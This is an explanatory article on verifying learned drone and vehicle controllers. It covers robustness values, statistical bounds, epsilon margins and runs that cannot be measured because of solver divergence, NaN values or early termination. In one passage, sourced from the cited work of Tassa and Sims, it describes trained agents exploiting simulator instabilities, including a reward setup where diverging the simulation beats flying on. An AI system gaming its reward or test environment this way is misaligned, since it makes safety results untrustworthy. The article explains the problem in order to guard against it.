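# How robustness verification of learned controllers should treat behaviours that cannot be measured

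## Learned controllers, simulated runs and robustness values

A learned controller is a control policy, usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training rather than hand-written rules. Researchers have trained such controllers to steer drones, cars and underwater vehicles. Engineers cannot tell from the network's weights whether the vehicle will stay clear of a wall, so they check how the controller behaves. In robustness verification, they commonly run the controller in a simulator, often hundreds or thousands of times, and compute a robustness value for each run. This number measures how far the run stayed from breaking a requirement.

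This works as long as every run has a robustness value. Suppose a neural network must land a drone on a pad beside a mast while keeping it at least 0.5 m from the mast. In one simulated landing, the physics solver diverges just after the two-second mark, and the drone's recorded position goes to infinity. In the last believable record, the drone is 0.9 m from the mast and getting closer. It has neither hit the mast nor landed. An engineer calculating the controller's failure rate will get a different result depending on whether she counts the run as a crash, excludes it from the total or repeats it. An unmeasurable behaviour is a run, or a set of possible runs, for which nobody can compute or observe a trustworthy robustness value. Solver divergence is one of several causes.

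### The closed loop

The controller and its surroundings form a closed loop: the controller's action changes the state of the world, and the new state determines what the controller senses next. Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, write the loop as two equations, here with lower-case letters:

$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t,\, u(y_t),\, v_t), \qquad y_t = g(x_t,\, w_t)$$

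The state $x_t$ holds position, speed, heading and any other quantities the simulator tracks. The function $g$ turns the state into an observation $y_t$, such as a set of lidar distances, and the network $u$ turns the observation into an action. The function $f$ then computes the next state. The terms $v_t$ and $w_t$ are noise, such as a gust of wind or a sensor error. Everything except $u$ belongs to the environment. A run is one execution from one initial state in one environment, and its trajectory is the sequence of states in that run.

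*Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works* (Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2023) uses a simpler loop, with no noise and a controller that reads the state directly, so the initial state determines the entire trajectory. If the solver diverges on a run from a given initial state, it will diverge again on an identical rerun, whereas in a noisy loop the rerun may well finish.

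### From a requirement to a number

Many safety requirements can be written as the condition that some quantity $c(x_t, t)$ never falls below zero. The robustness value ρ is then the lowest value of that quantity during the run.

$$\rho = \min_t \; c(x_t, t)$$

Cleaveland and colleagues apply this to a small racing car in a hallway with right-angled turns. A run in which the car comes within 1 m of the wall, and no closer, has a robustness value of 1. For the drone, $c$ is the distance to the mast minus the required 0.5 m. Here is a short landing that ran to its end:

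| Second | Distance to mast (m) | Distance minus 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 0.6 |

The lowest entry in the right-hand column is 0.3, so ρ = 0.3 m. The drone could have passed up to 0.3 m closer to the mast without breaking the requirement. If it had been 0.4 m from the mast at second 3, ρ would have been −0.1 m.

Now suppose that the solver had diverged after second 2, as in the landing described earlier. The minimum over the surviving records is 0.4 m. Further records can lower a minimum but never raise it, so 0.4 m is a ceiling on the true value and nothing in the data supplies a floor. (If a surviving record were already negative, the matter would be settled, because a drone that has come too close to the mast cannot undo it later.)

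The same minimum appears in control theory. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method that computes the largest minimum distance to the set of failure states that any control signal can achieve. Verification of a learned controller concerns only the actions that controller takes. Without disturbances, a run's ρ can therefore never exceed the Hamilton-Jacobi value at its starting state. If that value is positive and ρ is negative, some other control signal would have kept the drone safe.

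Papers differ slightly on what the sign of ρ must mean. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees Satisfying Temporal Logic Specifications* (Krasowski, Akella and colleagues, 2022) requires ρ to be zero or more exactly when the run satisfies the requirement. *A Scenario Approach to Risk-Aware Safety-Critical System Verification* (Akella, Ahmadi and Ames, 2022) requires only that a value of zero or more mean satisfactory behaviour, so a satisfactory run may still get a negative value. This second kind of measure is conservative, meaning that its errors can only make the stated safety claim weaker than the truth.

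*Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals* (Fainekos and Pappas, 2009) gives the standard reason for scoring a signal with a number instead of a pass or fail. It compares two oscillating signals under the requirement that whenever a signal drops below −10, it must rise above 10 within 2 time units. Both signals pass, so a pass/fail score would rate them the same, but one passes only barely and fails when Fainekos and Pappas add a bounded amount of noise to it.

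### Signal temporal logic

"Never come within 0.5 m of the mast" is a very simple requirement. For requirements with deadlines and sequences, most of this literature uses signal temporal logic, a formal language whose basic statements compare a measured quantity with a threshold. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) sets out the numerical operation for each way of combining statements. "Always" becomes a minimum over time, because the worst moment determines the value. "Eventually" becomes a maximum, because the statement only has to hold at one moment. "And" takes the smaller of two values, "or" takes the larger, and "not" flips the sign.

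Suppose the drone must also be no more than 0.6 m from the centre of the pad at some moment within 4 seconds. If the closest it gets is 0.1 m, this part of the requirement has the value 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 m. The clearance part had the value 0.3 m. Because the two parts are joined by "and", the whole requirement takes the smaller value, so ρ = 0.3 m.

Real specifications nest these operators. *pacSTL* (2025) tests a simulated quadrotor that must never rise above 1.5 m, must stay above 0.85 m after the first second, and must always have either a low translational speed or a low rate of rotation. The minimum is taken over all of these terms, even though the height terms are in metres and the speed terms are in squared speeds. A robustness value of 0.1 therefore does not necessarily mean 10 cm of clearance, and an engineer who sets a margin on it should know which term produced the minimum.

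Every formula with deadlines also has a time horizon. *Feasibility-aware Learning of Robust Temporal Logic Controllers using BarrierNet* (2025) defines it as the earliest future time needed to determine whether the formula holds and how robustly. For the landing, the horizon is 4 seconds. A recording that stops at second 2 gives an upper bound on the robustness of the "always" part, as before, and a lower bound on that of the "eventually" part, since the drone may still get closer to the pad.

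Fainekos and Pappas clip each time window to the span for which the signal exists, and they follow the usual convention that a minimum over an empty set is +∞ and a maximum over an empty set is −∞. If the requirement is "stay clear of the mast between seconds 3 and 4" and the recording ends at second 2, the window is empty and ρ is +∞, the highest possible score, even though the recording contains no data for those seconds. The convention is mathematically sound, but a script that implements it without checking the length of the recording will count missing data as a pass.

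### Worst-case and probabilistic claims

A robustness value describes one run, but a safety claim has to cover runs that nobody has simulated. There are two ways to make such a claim.

A worst-case claim covers every run from a given set of initial states and disturbances. Wang and colleagues define an especially strong version, the forward-invariant set, which the closed loop never leaves if it starts inside. Simulated runs cannot establish such a claim directly, however many there are, because a region of initial states contains infinitely many points. Worst-case verification instead computes with whole sets of states and encloses everything the system could reach in a larger set. If that larger set avoids the mast, every run does too. The enclosures grow looser as the network gets bigger, and *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) puts the practical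 limit of this analysis at controllers with hundreds of neurons.

A probabilistic claim covers most runs from a given distribution, and it comes with a confidence level. Krasowski and colleagues use a very simple version, adapted from earlier work by Akella and others. Draw $N$ independent runs, compute ρ for each, and call the lowest value $\rho_N^*$. Then for any tolerated failure probability η (many papers write ε for it, which invites confusion with the epsilon margin):

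$$P\big[\,P(\rho \ge \rho_N^*) \ge 1-\eta\,\big] \;\ge\; 1-(1-\eta)^N$$

The inner probability is over the next run, and the outer one is over the sample of $N$ runs. The lowest of the $N$ values is too high a bound only if all $N$ runs missed the worst η share of behaviours, which has a probability of at most $(1-\eta)^N$. With η at 1 per cent, 299 runs are enough for 95 per cent confidence. If ρ is zero or more in all 299, the engineer can state with 95 per cent confidence that at least 99 per cent of landings from that distribution meet the requirement.

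She may not state that the drone never hits the mast. Her claim would still hold if a gust caused a crash in one landing out of 200, and 299 runs would miss it about 22 per cent of the time. Akella and colleagues interpret η as a volume. When they draw initial conditions and controller parameters uniformly, η bounds the weighted share of them that could lead to a violation. The bound does not show where in the space that share lies, but the number of runs needed does not depend on how complicated the system is.

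*pacSTL* compares two methods on a quadrotor. The first simulated 1,500 trajectories, recorded the interval of robustness values and checked it on 1,500 more. The interval ran from 0.0631 to 0.1195, with η at about 2.2 per cent. The second method estimated the set of states the quadrotor could reach and derived the robustness values from that set. Its interval was wider, from 0.0350 to 0.1305, and its η was higher, at about 9.1 per cent, but it needs no new samples when the requirement changes. Both intervals lie above zero, so in this test either method supports the claim that the quadrotor probably meets its specification.

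Verification methods of both kinds aim to be sound, meaning that what they certify should be true. For the worst case, Lu and colleagues treat a verifier as a function that takes a region of initial states and outputs 1 or 0. The verifier is sound if an output of 1 guarantees that every state in the region leads to a successful run. It is incomplete if it outputs 0 for some region where every state leads to a successful run. Verifiers are commonly sound but incomplete, so a 0 may mean either that there is a real violation or that the proof failed. A sound probabilistic method may certify something false, but no more often than its confidence level permits.

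Soundness is always relative to a model and to conditions. Cleaveland and colleagues note that neural-network controllers verified as safe in simulation can still perform poorly in the real world. The inequality above holds only if the runs are independent draws from the stated distribution and every run has a robustness value. Without these conditions, the method is plain testing, which the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) describes as widely used and without formal guarantees.

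How much a missing value matters also depends on the task. In *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) distinguish searching for any disturbance that makes the system fail from estimating the probability of failure. A search succeeds once one run has a negative ρ, regardless of the other runs, but a probability estimate needs a verdict on every run or a good reason for leaving some out.

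### A thousand landings

The following numbers are invented to illustrate the conventions. An engineer simulates 1,000 landings of the drone beside the mast. She does not trust the simulator to be accurate to the centimetre, so she sets an epsilon margin ε of 0.2 m. A landing counts as safe only if its robustness value is at least 0.2 m, meaning the drone stays at least 0.7 m from the mast throughout.

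| Robustness value ρ | Landings | Requirement | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m or more | 950 | met | met |
| from 0 to just under 0.2 m | 20 | met | missed |
| below 0 | 5 | broken | missed |
| no value | 25 | unknown | unknown |

Papers in this field often report a satisfaction rate. *Correct-by-Construction Behavior Tree Synthesis from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026), for instance, defines it as the fraction of trials that satisfy all specifications. To compute the failure rate, which is its complement, the engineer must decide which landings to count in the numerator and which in the denominator. The engineer can classify 975 of the landings from the table. Of these, 25 missed the margin, 20 narrowly and 5 by breaking the requirement.

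Of the 1,000 landings, 25 count as failures and another 25 have no robustness value. The sample's failure rate is 2.5 per cent if all the landings without a value were safe, and 5 per cent if they were all failures. The controller, the simulator and the margin are the same in both cases. An engineer whose client tolerates a failure rate of 3 per cent would therefore approve the controller if they assumed those 25 landings were safe, and reject it if they assumed they were failures.

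## When a run has no usable robustness value

Before choosing between 2.5 and 5 per cent, the engineer should find out why 25 of her landings have no robustness value.

A run has a usable robustness value ρ if its records cover enough time to determine ρ, every quantity in the requirement is a finite number throughout those records, and the numbers come from the intended physics. A run that fails any of these conditions is unmeasurable, even if a script prints a number. A run can be measurable for one requirement and unmeasurable for another. For instance, the landing that broke off after second 2 still shows whether the drone stayed clear of the mast for the first second.

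The causes differ in what they reveal. A missing value may be evidence about the controller, about the test equipment, or about neither.

### The controller or its program aborts

Learned controllers often run inside a larger program that decides what the robot does next. *Verifiable Learned Behaviors via Motion Primitive Composition* (Benton, Solowjow and Akella, 2023) uses a language model to arrange ready-made skills into a directed graph that the robot follows. A behaviour may not finish if an underlying controller fails or a mistake in the graph causes a runtime error. In the paper's simulated example, an agent explores a 10-by-10 grid with 30 obstacles and 3 goals, and its navigation skill accepts only cells that the agent can reach. If the graph sends the agent to a cell walled off by obstacles, the skill has no valid target, the program stops, and there is no complete trajectory from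 which to compute ρ.

Benton and colleagues give such a run the value −1. That makes sense here because the graph is part of what they are verifying, and a robot that used the same graph would get stuck in the same place. They also sample only starting conditions from which the behaviour can begin.

Other aborts come from the test equipment. MuJoCo, a physics engine that many robotics researchers use, reserves its memory before a simulation begins. According to the *Simulation* chapter of its documentation, a run that needs more memory than this ends in an error. The same landing might finish with a larger allocation. Equipment faults can still occur mostly in bad runs, because the demand for memory grows with the number of contacts between bodies, and a drone tangled up with a mast makes more contacts than one that lands cleanly.

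### The physics diverges

A simulator advances the state in small time steps, and each step adds a small error. In *DeepMind Control Suite*, a collection of simulated control tasks, Tassa, Doron and colleagues (2018) say these errors are the main reason simulated physics becomes unstable. Shorter steps are more stable but need more computation. In an unstable run, the errors compound. A slightly wrong position produces a huge contact force, which produces a huge velocity, and soon the numbers are too large for the computer to store. They become infinity or NaN ("not a number"), which floating-point arithmetic returns for operations without a meaningful result, such as ∞ − ∞ or 0/0.

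A script can easily count an infinite value as safe. If the drone's position becomes infinite after second 2, so does its distance from the mast, and the five clearances are 1.6, 0.9, 0.4, ∞ and ∞. The minimum is 0.4 m, so with a margin of 0.2 m the script reports a safe landing, even though the drone's final position is infinitely far from the pad.

With NaN, the result depends on how the script is written. Under IEEE 754, the standard for floating-point arithmetic, a sum or difference that includes NaN is NaN, so a NaN position gives a NaN clearance. Any comparison of NaN with a number by <, ≤, >, ≥ or = is false. The minimum has no single rule. The 2008 edition of the standard defined a minimum that ignores an ordinary NaN when the other value is a number. The 2019 edition replaced it with two operations, one that returns NaN and one that returns the number. Programming languages vary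 too:

| How the script takes the minimum | Result for 1.6, 0.9, 0.4, NaN, NaN |
|---|---|
| NumPy's `min` | NaN |
| NumPy's `nanmin` | 0.4 |
| C's `fmin`, applied to each value in turn | 0.4 |
| Python's built-in `min` | 0.4 (but NaN if the list starts with NaN) |
| A loop that keeps a value if it is lower than the lowest so far | 0.4 |

Every method that returns 0.4 counts the diverged landing as a pass. If the loop starts from +∞ and all the records are NaN, it ends at +∞, the same result as for an empty time window.

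A script that returns NaN for a run without a robustness value can still miscount that run later. Suppose all 25 landings without a value have ρ = NaN. One script counts a failure whenever ρ < 0.2. This comparison is false for NaN, so the script counts 25 failures in 1,000 landings, or 2.5 per cent. Another script counts a safe landing whenever ρ ≥ 0.2. This comparison is also false for NaN, so the script counts 950 safe landings, which gives a failure rate of 5 per cent. The two scripts agree on every ordinary number, but how they treat missing values depends on the direction of the inequality, which the programmer may have chosen without noticing this effect.

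The remedy is to check that every record is finite before computing anything from it. *Dealing with NaNs and infs*, a page in the documentation of the reinforcement-learning library Stable-Baselines3, warns that invalid numbers often spread through a program without crashing it. NumPy can be set to raise an error when an operation creates an invalid value, but adding 1 to an existing NaN still raises no error or warning. Stable-Baselines3 therefore offers a wrapper that monitors actions, observations and rewards, and can stop the program at the first invalid value and report where it came from.

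### What the software does after a numerical error

A finiteness check cannot detect bad numbers that the simulator has already replaced. At each step, MuJoCo checks positions, velocities and accelerations, and resets the simulation if any are invalid or too large. MuJoCo's *XML Reference* lists this automatic reset as on by default, though users can turn it off. A reset returns the bodies to the model's reference position and sets their velocities and the clock to zero.

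Suppose the drone's reference position is 3 m from the mast. After the divergence, the recorded clearances might be 1.6, 0.9, 0.4, 2.5 and 2.5. All are finite, and ρ is again 0.4 m. The simulator's clock also restarts from zero, so a script that runs until the clock reaches 4 seconds records parts of two flights. The engineer can catch this by checking that time never runs backwards. She can also read MuJoCo's warning counters, but she must do so before resetting the simulator for the next landing, because that reset clears them.

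The robot-learning framework mjlab, which uses MuJoCo models, can save recent states to disk when NaN or infinity appears, but this feature is off by default, according to its *NaN Guard* page. A separate option ends the affected episode and lets training continue, which the same page calls "a band-aid, not a cure". In RLlib, Ray's reinforcement-learning library, an environment can signal that a step has failed, and the library then resets the environment. Comments in the source code suggest this for external simulators that crash regularly and mention that it keeps the error out of the log. Losing an occasional episode may do little harm in training, but in verification it could leave the engineer with 1,000 finished landings and no record that 1,025 were attempted.

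Some programs stop before a run is finished. In *Non-linearity errors and zero-crossing errors while training a RL Agent*, a question on a MathWorks forum, a user trains an agent to fly a simulated aircraft in Simulink. The solver cuts its step size to the minimum, still fails to converge, and halts with an error about a hundred-millionth of a second into the run. The aircraft can hardly have moved by then, which suggests a fault in the model or its starting state rather than a bad manoeuvre.

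Sierra/SM, a solid mechanics code rather than a robotics simulator, is at the other extreme. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Error Recovery*, it continues by default through some non-physical conditions, for example by ignoring a particle whose deformation has become impossible. Such a run yields finite numbers, but from a slightly different physical model. A halt is less convenient, but the engineer can at least see that the value is missing.

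### When the controller makes the simulator diverge

Divergence is the hardest cause to classify. Only simulations diverge, so a solver error does not show that a real drone would have hit anything, but the controller may have caused the error. Simulately's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a community guide to robot simulators, lists large joint forces, a large time step and severe self-collision as possible causes of MuJoCo's instability warning. The engineer chose the time step, but the controller's commands affect the forces and collisions. A network that keeps switching the rotors between zero and full thrust is harder to simulate stably than a smooth one, and it would probably fly a real drone badly too.

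Training can make this worse. Tassa and colleagues observe that learning agents are good at finding and exploiting instabilities. They cite Karl Sims's 1994 remark that any bug that lets energy leak into a simulation will inevitably be found and exploited. Training may even reward divergence. Suppose the drone receives a small penalty for every step until it lands, and a NaN ends the episode with no further penalty. A drone far from the pad can get a better score by breaking the simulator than by flying on. In the Control Suite, nearly all rewards lie between 0 and 1, so ending an episode early could not raise the score.

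To investigate a diverged landing, the engineer can repeat it with the same initial state and noise but a shorter time step. Simulately suggests going from 0.005 to 0.002 seconds, or as low as 0.00001 for debugging. If the landing now finishes, and its robustness value barely changes as the step shrinks further, the original step was too coarse and caused the divergence. The finer simulation also provides the missing ρ, which may be negative.

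If the simulated landing diverges at every step size, the model may be defective, or the controller may be issuing commands for which the model was never valid. Testing a second controller can help distinguish these causes. If a hand-written controller finishes from all 25 initial states and the learned one from none, the learned controller's commands are at least part of the cause, although this does not prove a collision.

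Runs that finish can have the same problem. A controller that gains a little energy from integration errors may produce a complete record of plausible numbers. Instability in MuJoCo is associated with increasing energy, and the simulator can record kinetic and potential energy during a run. If the drone's energy rises by more than its rotors and the wind could have supplied, the run's robustness value is untrustworthy even though nothing diverged. For the Control Suite, Tassa and colleagues ran several learning algorithms on every task and revised the designs until they were satisfied that the physics was stable and could not be exploited.

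### The run ends too early

A run may stop before the requirement's time horizon, called the formula length in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann, Qin and colleagues, 2023). When deadlines are nested, their lengths add up. Suppose that whenever a gust strikes in the first 4 seconds, the drone must be at least 1 m from the mast again within 1 second. Checking this can take 5 seconds of flight. If a gust pushes the drone to 0.8 m at 3.6 seconds and the recording stops at 4 seconds with the drone still too close, the drone has 0.6 seconds left to recover. The rest of the flight could satisfy or break the requirement, so the verdict is inconclusive. Lindemann and colleagues handle such cases by predicting the rest of the run and putting a statistical bound on the prediction error.

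When a run has no usable robustness value, the cause is often a step limit carried over from training. The Control Suite's tasks have no natural end, and Tassa and colleagues use episodes of 1,000 steps because performance over an infinite horizon is difficult to measure. That limit is reasonable for a training score, but checking a safety requirement may take a longer run. At MuJoCo's default time step of 0.002 seconds, 1,000 physics steps cover only 2 seconds of flight.

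A run that stops at such a limit is normally not evidence about the controller or the equipment, because the engineer chose the limit. If a requirement has no deadline, such as that the drone must "eventually land", no finite recording of a hovering drone can prove that it has failed. Lindemann and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring every time interval in a formula to be bounded. With a deadline of 4 seconds, a drone still hovering at second 4 has broken the requirement, which is evidence about the controller.

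### A quantity is undefined or missing

Some requirements use quantities that are undefined in some states. Suppose the engineer requires the time to collision, which is the distance to the mast divided by the closing speed, to stay above 2 seconds. If the drone hovers 0.9 m away, the closing speed is zero and NumPy returns infinity, which is sensible because the drone is not approaching. If the drone has hit the mast and come to rest against it, the distance is also zero and 0/0 gives NaN, so the collision itself caused the missing value. The fault is in how she wrote the requirement, but excluding the run would remove a crash from her results.

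In other runs the quantity exists but is not recorded. According to MuJoCo's *XML Reference*, sensor readings stay constant when a user turns off sensor computations. They are zero if the sensors were off from the start, and otherwise they keep the last computed value. A distance sensor that was off from the start therefore gives a clearance of −0.5 m and a false failure. One that froze at 0.9 m gives 0.4 m for the rest of the flight, whatever the drone does. These are faults in the test equipment, and they do not produce a NaN.

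Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EAST*, injected faults into simulated robot arms, for instance by delaying an arm's commands. They accept a test only if the records confirm that the planned fault took effect and contain what is needed to judge safety. They do not count missing evidence as a sign that the robot behaved safely. In each repetition of their main comparison, they covered all 74 admissible combinations of task, controller and type of fault, but obtained valid evidence for only 63.

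### The trigger never occurs

Many requirements have the form "if this happens, the controller must do that". If the triggering event never happens, the requirement holds automatically, which logicians call vacuous satisfaction. Signal temporal logic treats "if A then B" as "not A, or B", so the robustness value is the larger of the two parts. Suppose a gust means wind above 8 m/s. Write $w_t$ for the wind speed and $r_t$ for the robustness of the drone's recovery after time $t$:

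$$\rho = \min_t \max(8 - w_t,\; r_t)$$

In a calm landing where the wind never exceeds 3 m/s, every term is at least 5, so ρ is at least 5. In another landing, the wind jumps from 3 to 9 m/s and the drone recovers with 0.3 m to spare, so ρ is 0.3. The calm landing scores much higher even though the drone never had to recover, partly because its value is a wind speed and the other is a distance.

The calm landing's record is complete, and its robustness value is correct for the requirement as written. Whether the engineer can use that value depends on what she claims. Calm landings count as passes if she claims that landings from her distribution satisfy the requirement, but they provide no evidence that the drone recovers from gusts. If only 12 of her 1,000 landings contain a gust, she has 12 runs that test recovery.

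If no gust occurs in a run, that reflects the simulated weather and isn't evidence about the controller or the equipment. But a controller can also avoid a trigger. A drone that never comes within 1 m of the pad satisfies every requirement that begins "once within 1 m of the pad". Tian and colleagues give the example of a robot that is supposed to pass an object from one arm to the other. If the run ends before the handover, a fault planned for the handover doesn't test the controller. They therefore check separately whether each valid test exposed the controller to the intended challenge.

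### Verifier timeouts and non-measurable sets

When a worst-case verifier times out on a region of initial states, the engineer lacks a proof that covers the whole region. This differs from a failed run, because a simulation from any single point in the region may still give a usable ρ.

The word "measurable" also has a technical meaning in probability theory. A probability distribution assigns probabilities to a particular family of sets, and sets outside that family are non-measurable. A robustness function $\rho$ is measurable if, for every number $a$, the set of trajectories with $\rho \ge a$ belongs to the family. Without this property, "the probability that $\rho$ is at least zero" might be undefined. Lindemann and colleagues note that the robustness functions of signal temporal logic are measurable.

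For trajectories with finitely many time steps, the reason is short. If $f$ and $g$ are measurable, then

$$\{\min(f,g) \ge a\} = \{f \ge a\} \cap \{g \ge a\}, \qquad \{\max(f,g) \ge a\} = \{f \ge a\} \cup \{g \ge a\}$$

The family contains the intersection and the union of any two of its sets, so minima and maxima of measurable functions are measurable. Changing the sign of a measurable function also leaves it measurable. A robustness value over a fixed number of steps combines simple quantities, such as distances, through finitely many of these operations.

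A diverged landing has no robustness value, but the set of all diverged landings is usually measurable in this mathematical sense, so the engineer can estimate its probability like any other. If all 25 of her missing values came from divergence, her estimate is 2.5 per cent.

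## What an epsilon margin guarantees

The engineer set her epsilon margin of 0.2 m to allow for small errors in the simulator. Whether a larger margin could also allow for the 25 landings without a robustness value depends on what a margin guarantees. Researchers use "robust", often with an ε attached, for several different guarantees.

### Three meanings of epsilon-robustness

The epsilon margin concerns a single run, whose robustness value ρ must be at least ε.

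A controller or other program is input-robust if no change in its inputs up to a given size changes its output much or makes the system unsafe. In *Robust Monitoring for Medical CPS*, Finkbeiner, Keller and colleagues define a version of this for a runtime monitor, a program that watches a medical device and raises alarms. If the difference between two input sequences is within an input bound, the difference between the monitor's outputs must be within an output bound. An error may affect any number of readings, as long as its total or its largest value stays within the input bound.

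Tolerance means that the whole system still meets its requirement when physical parameters, such as a vehicle's mass or the wind strength, deviate from their expected values by up to a given amount.

None of these properties implies another. Suppose three drones must each stay at least 0.5 m from the mast for 4 seconds. Their engineer wants a margin of 0.2 m and wants them to stay safe if a sensor is wrong by 2 cm or the wind pushes 10 per cent harder than expected.

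Drone A sits on the ground, 0.9 m from the mast. Its network keeps the motors off while the distance sensor reads at least 0.89 m, and otherwise steers the drone towards the mast. With an accurate sensor the drone never moves, so ρ is 0.4 m, and a slightly stronger wind cannot move the drone. But if the sensor reads 2 cm too low, the drone takes off and hits the mast.

Drone B hovers 0.9 m from the mast in a steady wind that would accelerate it towards the mast at 1 m/s². Its network ignores the sensors and always commands exactly the thrust that cancels this wind. ρ is again 0.4 m, and sensor errors have no effect. If the wind pushes 10 per cent harder, an acceleration of 0.1 m/s² towards the mast remains. In 4 seconds the drone drifts ½ × 0.1 × 4² = 0.8 m and ends up 0.1 m from the mast.

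Drone C sits on the ground 0.55 m from the mast, and its network never starts the motors. Neither error can move it, but ρ is only 0.05 m.

| Drone | Margin of 0.2 m | Safe with a 2 cm sensor error | Safe with 10 per cent more wind |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | no | yes |
| B | yes | yes | no |
| C | no | yes | yes |

Each drone lacks one property and has the other two, so even two of them together do not guarantee the one that is left.

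In simulation, too, a controller can be safe under expected conditions but have little tolerance for deviations from them. *Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers Against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems* (Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated four-wheeled car that must stay between two boundaries and not go too fast. Its trained controller succeeds under the default settings, but it drives erratically and crosses a boundary after a change to two multipliers that determine how strongly the car responds to steering and speed commands. An earlier version of the work, *Investigating Robustness in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023), describes a controller that balances a pole on a cart by pushing the cart with a force of 10 N. With a force of 20 N, the pole falls.

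Zhang and colleagues define a controller's tolerance as the largest set of deviations under which every possible run has a ρ of zero or more. They search for the smallest deviation that breaks the requirement rather than compute the whole set, which may have an irregular shape or consist of separate pieces. They look for the smallest because small deviations are the most likely in practice. An outer search proposes a deviation, and an inner search looks for the run with the lowest ρ under it. Finding a violation disproves a claimed tolerance, but the claim may still be false if they find none.

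The meaning of "robustness" varies even within this one project. The 2023 version reserves the word for parameter deviations and renames ρ the "STL satisfaction value", after signal temporal logic. The 2025 version calls ρ the robustness value again and uses "tolerance" for deviations. Castiglioni, Loreti and Tini (2022), in *RobTL*, measure robustness as the distance between a system's behaviour with and without a perturbation, and they expect different applications to need different definitions. A reader who meets the claim that a controller is "0.2-robust" should therefore check what quantity the 0.2 refers to and in which units.

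### Why ρ is a distance

A run's ρ also guarantees something about nearby runs. Fainekos and Pappas prove this by comparing ρ with an exact quantity they call the robustness degree.

They first define how far apart two trajectories are. The distance between $x$ and $x'$ is the largest gap between them at any one time:

$$d(x, x') = \max_t \; |x_t - x'_t|$$

The robustness degree $D(x)$ is positive if the trajectory $x$ satisfies the requirement and negative if $x$ breaks it. Its size, $|D(x)|$, is the distance from $x$ to the nearest trajectory with the opposite verdict (strictly, the greatest lower bound of the distances to such trajectories, because a nearest one may not exist). Every trajectory closer to $x$ than $|D(x)|$ therefore gets the same verdict as $x$.

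Computing $D(x)$ is usually impractical because it requires describing every trajectory that satisfies the requirement. Fainekos and Pappas give a construction for sampled records that goes through every possible pattern of true and false statements over time. A requirement with two basic statements has four combinations of true and false at each record, so five records give $4^5 = 1{,}024$ patterns. A thousand records give about $10^{602}$.

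ρ takes one pass through the record, and it can never overstate the robustness degree. For the drone, the argument is short. Suppose a second flight $x'$ stays within a distance $e$ of the first flight $x$. At every moment, its clearance from the mast differs by at most $e$, because moving a drone by some amount cannot change its distance from a fixed object by more than that amount. Taking a minimum or a maximum cannot enlarge the difference. If no number in a list changes by more than $e$, neither does the lowest or the highest. Changing the sign leaves the size of the difference alone. The recursive rules for ρ use only these operations, so:

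$$|\rho(x) - \rho(x')| \;\le\; d(x, x')$$

Now suppose that $x$ has a positive ρ and that $x'$ breaks the requirement. Then $\rho(x')$ is at most zero, so $d(x, x')$ is at least $\rho(x)$. This holds for every flight that breaks the requirement, including the nearest one, so $D(x) \ge \rho(x)$. The same argument works with the signs reversed when $x$ breaks the requirement. In both cases:

$$|\rho(x)| \;\le\; |D(x)|$$

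Therefore, if ρ exceeds ε, every trajectory within ε of the recorded one satisfies the requirement. If ρ equals ε, a trajectory exactly ε away may lie on the boundary, where ρ is zero and does not determine the verdict. The completed landing had a ρ of 0.3 m, so any flight that stays less than 0.3 m from it at every moment keeps the required distance from the mast.

The argument holds only for quantities that change no faster than the state does, such as distances. Squared speed can change faster. At 3 m/s, an extra 0.1 m/s raises it from 9 to 9.61, so a robustness value of 0.5 in squared speed does not cover a speed error of 0.1 m/s. For such quantities, the engineer must first divide ρ by the fastest rate at which the quantity can change with the state.

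### When ρ understates the margin

Fainekos and Pappas prove that ρ equals the robustness degree when a run satisfies a requirement made only from "and" and "always", such as the drone's clearance requirement. If the requirement contains "or" or "eventually", ρ can be much smaller than the robustness degree.

One of their examples has two clauses, which can be pictured as the ranges of two radio beacons. A drone hovers at position 0 on a line and must always be within range of at least one beacon. Beacon 1 covers positions from −1 to 2 m, and beacon 2 covers −2 to 1 m. Together they cover −2 to 2 m, so the drone can drift up to 2 m in either direction before it loses contact, and the robustness degree is 2 m. To find ρ, a script measures the drone's distance from the nearest edge of each range, gets 1 m both times, and takes the larger value, so ρ is 1 m. The calculation treats the beacons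 separately and misses that one still covers the drone where the other's range ends.

The gap between ρ and the robustness degree can be infinite. Suppose the drone's position must always be either at least 0 or at most 0. Every flight satisfies this requirement, so the robustness degree is +∞. But if the drone hovers at 0, both clauses evaluate to 0, so ρ is 0. With a margin of 0.2 m, the engineer would reject this flight even though it could not have failed.

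These errors are at least conservative. If many runs narrowly fail a requirement with "or", she can try rewriting the requirement. Replacing the two beacon clauses with "always between −2 and 2 m" raises ρ to the exact value.

A margin also gives little direct information about timing. *Temporal Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications* (2022) explains that this kind of robustness concerns how uncertain a signal's value may be at each point in time. A delay matters only through the change in position it causes. If the drone never flies faster than 1 m/s, a delay of 0.2 seconds puts it at most 0.2 m from where it would have been, so a ρ of 0.3 m covers that delay. Without a speed limit, the engineer could not convert the delay into a distance.

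A margin can be converted into a tolerance in the same way. If a 10 per cent stronger wind moves the landing by at most 0.15 m at any moment, a ρ of 0.3 m is enough to tolerate that wind. Drone B failed because the wind moved it 0.8 m and its ρ was only 0.4 m. Cleaveland and colleagues use this idea to bound how much the risk of violating a requirement can differ between a simulated system and a perturbed version of it. If the system meets certain continuity and stability conditions, they calculate how far apart the trajectories can get. Otherwise, they estimate it from data. Small changes in a learned controller's input can lead to very different flights, as with drone A, so the bound must hold for the whole closed loop.

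### Motion between samples

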